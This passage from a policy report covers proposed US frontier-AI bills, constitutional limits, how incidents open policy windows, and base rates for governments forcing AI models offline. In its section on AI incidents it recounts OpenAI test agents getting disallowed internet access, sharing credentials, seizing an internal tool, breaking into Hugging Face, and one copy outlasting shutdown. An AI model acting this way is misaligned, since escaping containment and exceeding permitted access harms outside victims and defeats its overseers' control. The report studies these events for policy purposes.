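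4. The company could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Each order would have to state what the company must do to get it lifted, something Anthropic had to learn through negotiation in June 2026. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

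The finding in step 3 requires a present or impending risk, both foreseeable and material, that the model will contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An attack on the power grid could reach that level. The flaw that Amazon's researchers reported in Fable 5 probably would not have met the standard, because help with a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic found that several other models could do the same things.

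The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might make the question moot, because a company would break the law simply by building a model with one of the listed precursor traits.

### The comparison with medicines

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the federal government to have the power to block dangerous models, a few days before the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI had argued for licensing in 2023 but later changed its position.

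Supporters of such a power often compare AI models to medicines. A patient cannot tell whether a new drug is safe, and the company that makes it has the best evidence but also a strong reason to sell. American law therefore makes the company prove the drug is safe before selling it. Like the drug law of 1938, the SAFE AI Act lets officials object before a sale. The MONITOR Act is closer to the law of 1962, under which a company can no longer sell a drug just because the FDA has not objected.

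The comparison with drugs in some ways understates the risks of AI models. A bad drug mainly harms people who chose to take it, whereas a model that is good at hacking can harm people who have never used it. A company can also recall a drug, but not an open-weight model.

The comparison with drug approval fails in other ways. A drug has a specific use, and trials can measure whether it works, while a general model has millions of uses. Drugs also change slowly enough for a review of 180 days, the limit in the 1962 law. The Trump administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release in July 2026, and by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A 180-day review of GPT-5.6 would have ended after the model was out of date. An AI regulator would need to decide in weeks and let developers make small updates without prior approval.

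Officials who can block a product can use that power to help friends and punish critics. Anthropic's confidential draft bill addresses this by limiting when they may act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours. The company said the draft reflected proposals it had been making since June.

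These limits would make it harder to punish a company for its politics, but also harder to stop a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could leave the government with less legal power to prevent a release than it has now. The main problem is the word "imminent", because officials may know before release that a model could help cause a disaster without knowing of anyone who plans to use it that way.

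The July FRONTIER Act also required an imminent risk, but it added the hearing, the expiry dates and a duty to send every order to Congress. These procedures protect against favouritism by making officials explain themselves, and a new bill could keep them while dropping the word "imminent". The July version would have made emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter to Anthropic cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Commerce Secretary might argue that the bill still allowed an export letter on those grounds.

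### Competition with China

Opponents of prior approval warn that it would help China. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, an American company that waits three months for approval could lose much of its lead. Chinese companies also publish the weights of strong models, so blocking an American model may only send customers to a Chinese one that is nearly as capable and has weaker safeguards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government worried that too much regulation would discourage AI development.

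A ban on release need not slow development. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos while Anthropic withheld it from the public, so the United States still benefited from its abilities. Releasing a model publicly can even help competitors, who can train their own models on its answers. China already requires companies to register chatbots before launch, though mostly to control political content.

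A delay can also be useful when a rival is close behind. If security companies used their early access to Mythos to repair flaws, attackers who use Chinese models can't exploit those flaws either.

Unclear rules also hurt American companies. A European bank, for example, has little reason to rely on an American model that the US government might suddenly switch off without explanation. In an August letter, several senators told the administration that reviews of frontier models needed a basis in law, and that clear standards would "strengthen, not weaken, national security" by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted American models (Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

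The argument from competition is much stronger against the SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast models may improve, because they would slow American research itself and Chinese laboratories would not have to follow them. An agreement with China could solve this, but Congress cannot create one by passing a law.

### Who would do the testing

Licensing often protects established companies, which can afford the lawyers and may come to influence the regulator. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are partly meant to address this. Rep. Obernolte's office argued in July that by tying the rules to heavy spending on AI, the bill would let smaller companies build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

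That does little to stop the largest companies from influencing the people who check them. Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator with perhaps five possible customers would still have reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. The July FRONTIER Act would have required Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent, but the report would only have described the problem.

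The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach. Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for business, but the government would have to pay them enough to keep them from leaving to work for those companies. The institute also warns that the effectiveness of a rule against unsafe releases depends on CAISI's capacity to enforce it. If CAISI has too few staff to test every new model, officials will have to delay harmless models or approve some they have barely examined.

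Better staffing would not fully solve the problem, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. Government approval could therefore give customers false confidence. The limits of testing are a good reason not to treat approval as proof of safety, and to keep emergency orders available afterwards. They do little to justify leaving the decision to developers, who have to rely on similar tests and also stand to gain from a release.

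Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made that second point about the July FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, a risk was acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed it, and developers would have made the first judgement. A model expected to earn billions could justify a great deal of risk by that test, especially since the company would receive much of the benefit while strangers bore much of the harm.

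### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to release one could be an unconstitutional *prior restraint*.

Courts have disagreed about how far the government can restrict the publication of computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled that the government could not make the mathematician Daniel Bernstein get an export licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In 2001 an appeals court in New York upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that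 code can be speech but held that the government could regulate what the code does.

The New York court's reasoning fits a law on dangerous abilities, because an official who blocks a model that can shut down a power grid is objecting to what it can do rather than to its opinions. The government's position would be weaker if it tried to block a model for its political answers. It would also be weaker if the government tried to stop a researcher from publishing weights, because a researcher who posts a file looks more like a publisher than a developer who runs a paid service, which is closer to a machine.

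Procedure could also affect whether a licensing law survives in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to review films before they were shown only if the censor had to prove its case and a court could decide quickly. The July FRONTIER Act provides fast hearings and places the burden of proof on the Commerce Secretary, so it would come closer to meeting these conditions than a licensing law that makes the developer prove safety. Drafters could improve a licensing law's chances by adding short deadlines and quick access to a judge.

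Another objection is that Congress must decide whether the government should have this power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political significance. This is a serious problem for officials who use an old export law to take a model offline worldwide. It would be a much smaller problem under a new law that plainly let them do so, which is an argument for passing a bill. The SAFE AI Act would still be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress specified when CAISI could limit the growth of a model's abilities, rather than leaving that choice almost entirely to officials.

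### Prospects in 2027

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress. That should help all four proposals get hearings, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Supporters therefore need Republican votes and probably the president's support.

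Few Republicans have joined them so far. Maloy's support makes the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three Commerce Department bills with sponsors from both parties. Obernolte has not endorsed the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. He may find it hard to accept without the July version's limits on state laws, which his side wanted so that companies would not face a different set of rules in each state. Democrats may be equally reluctant to restore those limits.

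Democrats also have competing plans. Maria Cantwell, their senior member on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-principle framework in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Another bill, by the Republican Senate leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, seemed far from a deal that month (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

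An emergency shutdown power looks like the easiest measure to pass. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since said that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The president's order of 2 June disclaims any licensing requirement, so he would have to reverse a public position to support the MONITOR Act. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has even less chance of passing. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

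## What triggers intervention, and how likely the next orders are

The bills before Congress could stall for years, but an accident could get one passed in months. The American drug law of 1938 had been stalled in Congress for about four years when the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people. Political scientists have studied why some disasters change policy and many others don't, and their work helps explain which AI incidents have led governments to act.

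### Why some accidents change policy

In the 1980s John Kingdon described American policymaking as three streams that flow largely independently. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in the *problem stream*, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should fix. In the *policy stream*, experts develop proposals. The *politics stream* includes elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. A new law becomes possible when someone joins all three during a brief *policy window*. In 1937 the poisonings supplied the problem and changed the politics, and a bill was already pending.

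A worsening statistic, such as the crime rate, or a sudden *focusing event* can open a window for policy change. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, harmful, concentrated on a particular place or group, and known to the public and policymakers at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention it will get until afterwards. In his research, he looked for effects over the two years after an event.

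This helps explain why a plane crash gets more attention than the same number of deaths in separate car crashes. Two similar accidents close together also have more effect than one, because people can dismiss the first as a fluke. Foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash.

An event can also change policy in ways that have little to do with its causes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act before an official commission had begun to investigate. Conservatives had wanted many of the law's provisions for years. The government then moved FEMA, its disaster agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks had revealed no failing in emergency management that justified the move, and that the new focus on terrorism left the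 country less able to deal with natural disasters.

Other disasters change little because people disagree about the cause or because lawmakers lack the power to address it. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, Americans variously blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of school funding. Congress could not easily censor games or run local schools, so it mainly increased penalties and paid for school security. After Three Mile Island, where the damage was invisible from outside, the nuclear industry told Congress that the accident proved its backup systems worked. Regulators still kept several reactors shut because they could do so without a new law.

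### AI incidents as focusing events

The release of ChatGPT in 2022 drew much attention but did no comparable harm. Leicht (2024) concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the resulting policy window was too small for what campaigners hoped to achieve.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to Birkland's definition. It was unusual, it had identifiable victims, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", as Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported. But nobody was hurt, and the public learned of it well after OpenAI had seen the first signs of trouble. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reconstruct what happened inside the company:

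- On 26 May staff saw an agent using a message board and getting disallowed internet access, but did not shut it down.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. About 1,200 agents were using an internal tool to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, including credentials. Staff advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July another alert revealed that the agents had taken over that tool with administrator rights. OpenAI partly fixed the problem and resumed the tests two days later.
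- From 10 to 13 July, 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July.
- OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July, but found one last copy still running on 29 July.

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling these agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from managers who loosened the rules and overrode alarms. The distinction affects the remedy, because a new and mysterious kind of machine behaviour would most obviously call for research or a licensing law, while existing consumer law may be enough to punish a company whose managers ignored warnings. The timeline strongly supports the charge of bad management. It gives less support to their claim that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable, since OpenAI needed six days to find the last copy after it began shutting the models down.

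Whether such an incident leads to lasting rules also depends on preparation. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) compares the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19. It identifies four things that affect the result: how people frame the crisis, whether someone has accepted authority to respond, whether institutions already have a way to act, and whether the main parties' interests align. The paper is about international agreements, but whether institutions already had a way to act also explains much of what individual governments did in 2026. The Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models within hours because it already had an export-control system. Australia had no comparable rule for OpenAI's intrusion into its Medicare portal.

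Some writers doubt that warnings will be enough. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that most AI incidents will never make national headlines, and that the dangers may become more frequent without any single incident becoming much larger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which each developer compares its payoff from leading, *L*, with its payoff from following, *F*. A disaster costs everyone the same amount, *D*, whoever causes it. A developer is indifferent between leading and following when *L* = *F*, and *D* cancels out because it appears on both sides. In this model, a warning that makes developers fear disaster more therefore does not slow them down, and it can even speed up a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's.

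The result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. It also supports government action, because a liability law would make a disaster more expensive for the company that caused it.

The 2026 post *Warning shots* takes the opposite view, that governments can act before a catastrophe if politicians realise that AI threatens them personally. It compares this to how quickly governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before the first detonation. But those governments responded by building the weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the details of disarmament, which makes the precedent less encouraging. The post is still right that governments do not always wait for deaths, as several of the interventions below came before anyone had shown serious harm.

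### The interventions compared

Day counts in the table start on 16 July for the July breaches, the date of Hugging Face's announcement. For Grok, they start around 31 December 2025, because California's attorney general said on 14 January that the images had been spreading for two weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

| Date | Authority and target | Trigger | Harm done | Legal power | Days to action | Outcome |
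|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Feb 2023 | Italy: Replika | Press reports of risks to children and vulnerable users | None established | GDPR | Unclear | €5 million fine in 2025; company appealed |
| 30 Mar 2023 | Italy: ChatGPT | Data leak | Chat titles and possibly payment details exposed | GDPR | 10 | Back after four weeks; court annulled a later fine |
| 30 Jan 2025 | Italy: DeepSeek | Companies denied that EU law applied | None established | GDPR | Same day as their reply | Downloaded copies still worked |
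| 10–11 Jan 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia: Grok | Sexualised images | Abuse of real people's photographs | National blocking powers | About 10 | Access back within about three weeks |
| 14 Jan 2026 | California: xAI | Sexualised images | As above | State investigation | About 14 | Cease-and-desist letter two days later |
| 3 Mar 2026 | Pentagon: Anthropic | Refusal of contract terms | None | Two procurement laws | 5 | Two courts disagreed |
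| Late Apr 2026 | White House: Mythos | Hacking ability | None known | None; a request | About 21 | Access stayed limited |
| 12 Jun 2026 | Commerce Department: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | None known | Export controls | 3 from release | Controls lifted after 18 days |
| 26 Jun 2026 | White House: GPT-5.6 | Security concerns about a new model | None known | None; a request | Before release | Broad launch cleared 12 days later |
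| 24 Aug 2026 | Alabama: OpenAI | Hugging Face breach | Break-in at another company | State consumer law | 39 | Investigation open |
| By 9 Oct 2026 | EU AI Office: OpenAI and Anthropic | July breaches | Break-ins at several organisations | AI Act | Up to 85 | Commission preparing formal cases |
| 9 Oct 2026 | Super Intelligence Force: all developers | Anthropic's report of false visa applications | Very little | None cited | Same day | Voluntary guidance a week later |
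| 14 Oct 2026 | Federal Trade Commission: OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents | Break-ins at several organisations | Consumer-protection law | 90 | Investigation open |

*Realised harm* triggered the Grok blocks, the order against ChatGPT and the inquiries into the July breaches. The visa applications were closer to a *near miss*, because the State Department processed none of them. Official statistics can omit such events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events in which AI very nearly caused harm, while recent laws tend to define incidents more narrowly.

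A *capability finding* prompted the requests about Mythos and GPT-5.6. *Withheld information* contributed to the order against DeepSeek and was the deciding factor when California suspended Cruise. The June export order followed *a third party's report*, and journalists played a similar role in the Replika case. *Political conflict* was the main cause of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic and may have made the June export order harsher.

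The amount of harm did not determine how quickly officials acted. They moved within three days against DeepSeek, Fable 5 and the false visa applications, none of which was known to have caused serious harm. The investigations of the July breaches took weeks or months to produce formal demands, because an authority needs documents to prove a violation but can send an urgent letter on a suspicion.

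Some responses were also slower than the table suggests. OpenAI saw the first warning signs 51 days before Hugging Face's announcement, so the Federal Trade Commission's demand came 141 days after those signs.

### Whether intervention follows capability

The strongest models have not drawn the most orders, so model power alone does not explain when governments intervene. Among the measures that restricted a product or barred a company from contracts, only the June export order was based on fear of a model's dangerous capabilities. Italy acted over privacy, Indonesia and Malaysia over images, and the Pentagon over a contract. Replika, one of the restricted products, was far from the most capable AI of its time.

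Capable models and harmful incidents have not always led to government orders. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, but the Commerce Department did not take GPT-5.5 offline. Australia issued no order to OpenAI after the Medicare breach.

A model's capabilities seem to affect which officials get involved and when. After Mythos appeared, national-security officials began asking developers to delay releases, which privacy regulators had not done. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the Trump administration's change of course to Mythos's skill at finding software flaws, models that evaded their safeguards, and the dispute with Anthropic. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety group, had said in February that political opinion was shifting "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". He had an interest in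 saying so, but the requests about Mythos and GPT-5.6 support his claim.

An authority also needs a company it can reach. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reports of problems with self-driving cars and deepfakes. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber suspended its tests within nine days. Nobody could similarly stop the anonymous people who make deepfakes. This suggests orders will fall mostly on developers that host their own models, even if open-weight models become equally dangerous.

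### Information requests and orders to correct

Leading developers will almost certainly receive more compulsory requests for information within the next year. OpenAI alone received at least five between June and October 2026:

- New York's attorney general served a subpoena for 42 states on 12 June, as Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported.
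- Alabama followed in August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that its 17-page demand cited only a consumer-protection law but asked about every intrusion by an OpenAI model, not just the one at Hugging Face.
- California also served a subpoena, according to Nguyen and colleagues.
- The EU AI Office sent its formal request by early October.
- The Federal Trade Commission's demand on 14 October was more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency also planned to question executives and send demands to outside AI organisations.

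Most of these five actions followed the same breach, so they are not independent signs of a trend. But the Federal Trade Commission already plans more demands, and the AI Office can send its own without opening a formal case.

Orders to correct a specific problem are harder to count, because regulators have often combined them with a block. Italy let ChatGPT return on the condition that OpenAI change its notices and age checks, and Indonesia set conditions when it restored Grok. Brazil's data-protection authority issued a narrower order in July 2024 that stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts for about two months.

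The chance of at least one such order against a leading developer by December 2027 is probably somewhat better than even. The EU is the most likely source, but its procedure takes time, and a company can avoid an order by offering binding commitments. National privacy regulators can act faster.

### A base rate for forced withdrawals

A *base rate* is how often something has happened before. Here a forced withdrawal means a binding order that made a service unavailable in at least one country. Six leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) had about 23 developer-years between them from January 2023 to early December 2026, since xAI and DeepSeek began only in 2023. They faced four episodes: ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy, Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, and Anthropic's two models. The two Grok blocks count once because they had the same cause. The rate is therefore

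4 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.17 forced withdrawals per developer per year,

or about one for each developer every six years. For six developers, the expected number in the next year is 6 × 0.17 ≈ 1.04. If such events occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is

1 − e<sup>−1.04</sup> ≈ 65%.

With so few cases, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The answer also depends on what counts:

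| Cases used | Number | Chance of at least one in the next year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forced withdrawals since 2023 | 4 | 65% | 25–93% |
| Forced withdrawals in 2026 only | 2 | 88% | 23% to over 99% |
| Withdrawals over a dangerous ability since 2023 | 1 | 23% | 1–77% |

The last row is closest to what most people mean by a government shutting down a dangerous AI. It rests on a single case, so its range of 1% to 77% is too wide to rule out much.

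Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the past rate will continue. The EU did not have its present powers before August 2026, and officials and companies learned from the June order that a worldwide shutdown was possible. The events were also not independent, since one country's block can encourage another. The choice of developers biases the rate upward, because DeepSeek and xAI are on the list partly for their prominence, which attracts regulators. But the count omits less well-known orders and China's domestic enforcement, and including them would raise the rate.

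### Forecasts by others

Published forecasts mostly concern incidents or legislation. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects the number of AI incidents and hazards using data from January 2018 to October 2024. Its middle scenario reaches about 1,000 a month by 2030, while in its best case the number falls after 2025 under strong regulation. The method, exponential smoothing, extends past trends and gives recent months more weight, so it could not predict a new kind of event such as an agent escaping from a test. The counts also partly reflect how much people write about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) found that reported incidents were rising but remained a stable share of all AI-related events.

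In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that without a slowdown, AI might within six to 12 months be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). A speaker in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* predicted that members of both parties would enter the 2027 Congress convinced they had to act on AI.

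None of these forecasts gives a probability that a government will order a model offline, but they suggest that the causes of past orders will become more common. If Amodei's forecast came true, the figure in the last row of the table would be far too low.

### What could change the rate

Officials will receive more reports under new laws. Narrow reporting duties begin in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Neither state can stop a release, so another authority would have to act on the reports.

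Public opinion favours tougher action, at least in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data in November, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people who worry about AI may still vote based on other issues, such as the cost of living. Politicians will pay more attention if the midterm elections convince them that AI changed votes.

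Developers can make orders less likely by holding back dangerous models themselves, since regulators then have fewer products to withdraw. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. No government ordered OpenAI to shelve it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

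This restraint has limits. A company that withholds a model can still test it internally, which is how the July breaches happened. It also decides for itself which warnings to take seriously, and Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra did not satisfy regulators either. Ruberry (2026) observed in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the Federal Trade Commission confirmed its investigation two days after news of the delay and one day after OpenAI signed the White House accord.

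Agencies with small staffs will probably issue fewer detailed orders. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. In the United States, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration has cut the staff of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. But an agency that cannot examine a model itself has to rely on outsiders' reports, and it may find it easier to order a complete shutdown than a specific fix.

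Governments hesitate to intervene because of the economic stakes. Wilkinson and colleagues put private investment in American AI at $110 billion a year, and shutting down a leading model also disrupts the businesses that depend on it. The government issued the June order anyway, but the economic stakes probably help explain why it sought a way to restore the models within weeks. Future withdrawals of popular models may therefore be short unless someone has already been seriously hurt.

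Over the next year, the pressures for intervention look stronger than those against it. Investigations are already open, the EU can now use its powers, and agents are still difficult to contain. A forced withdrawal in at least one country is therefore more likely than not. A worldwide shutdown over a dangerous ability is less likely, perhaps one in four, though a single serious incident could quickly raise those odds.
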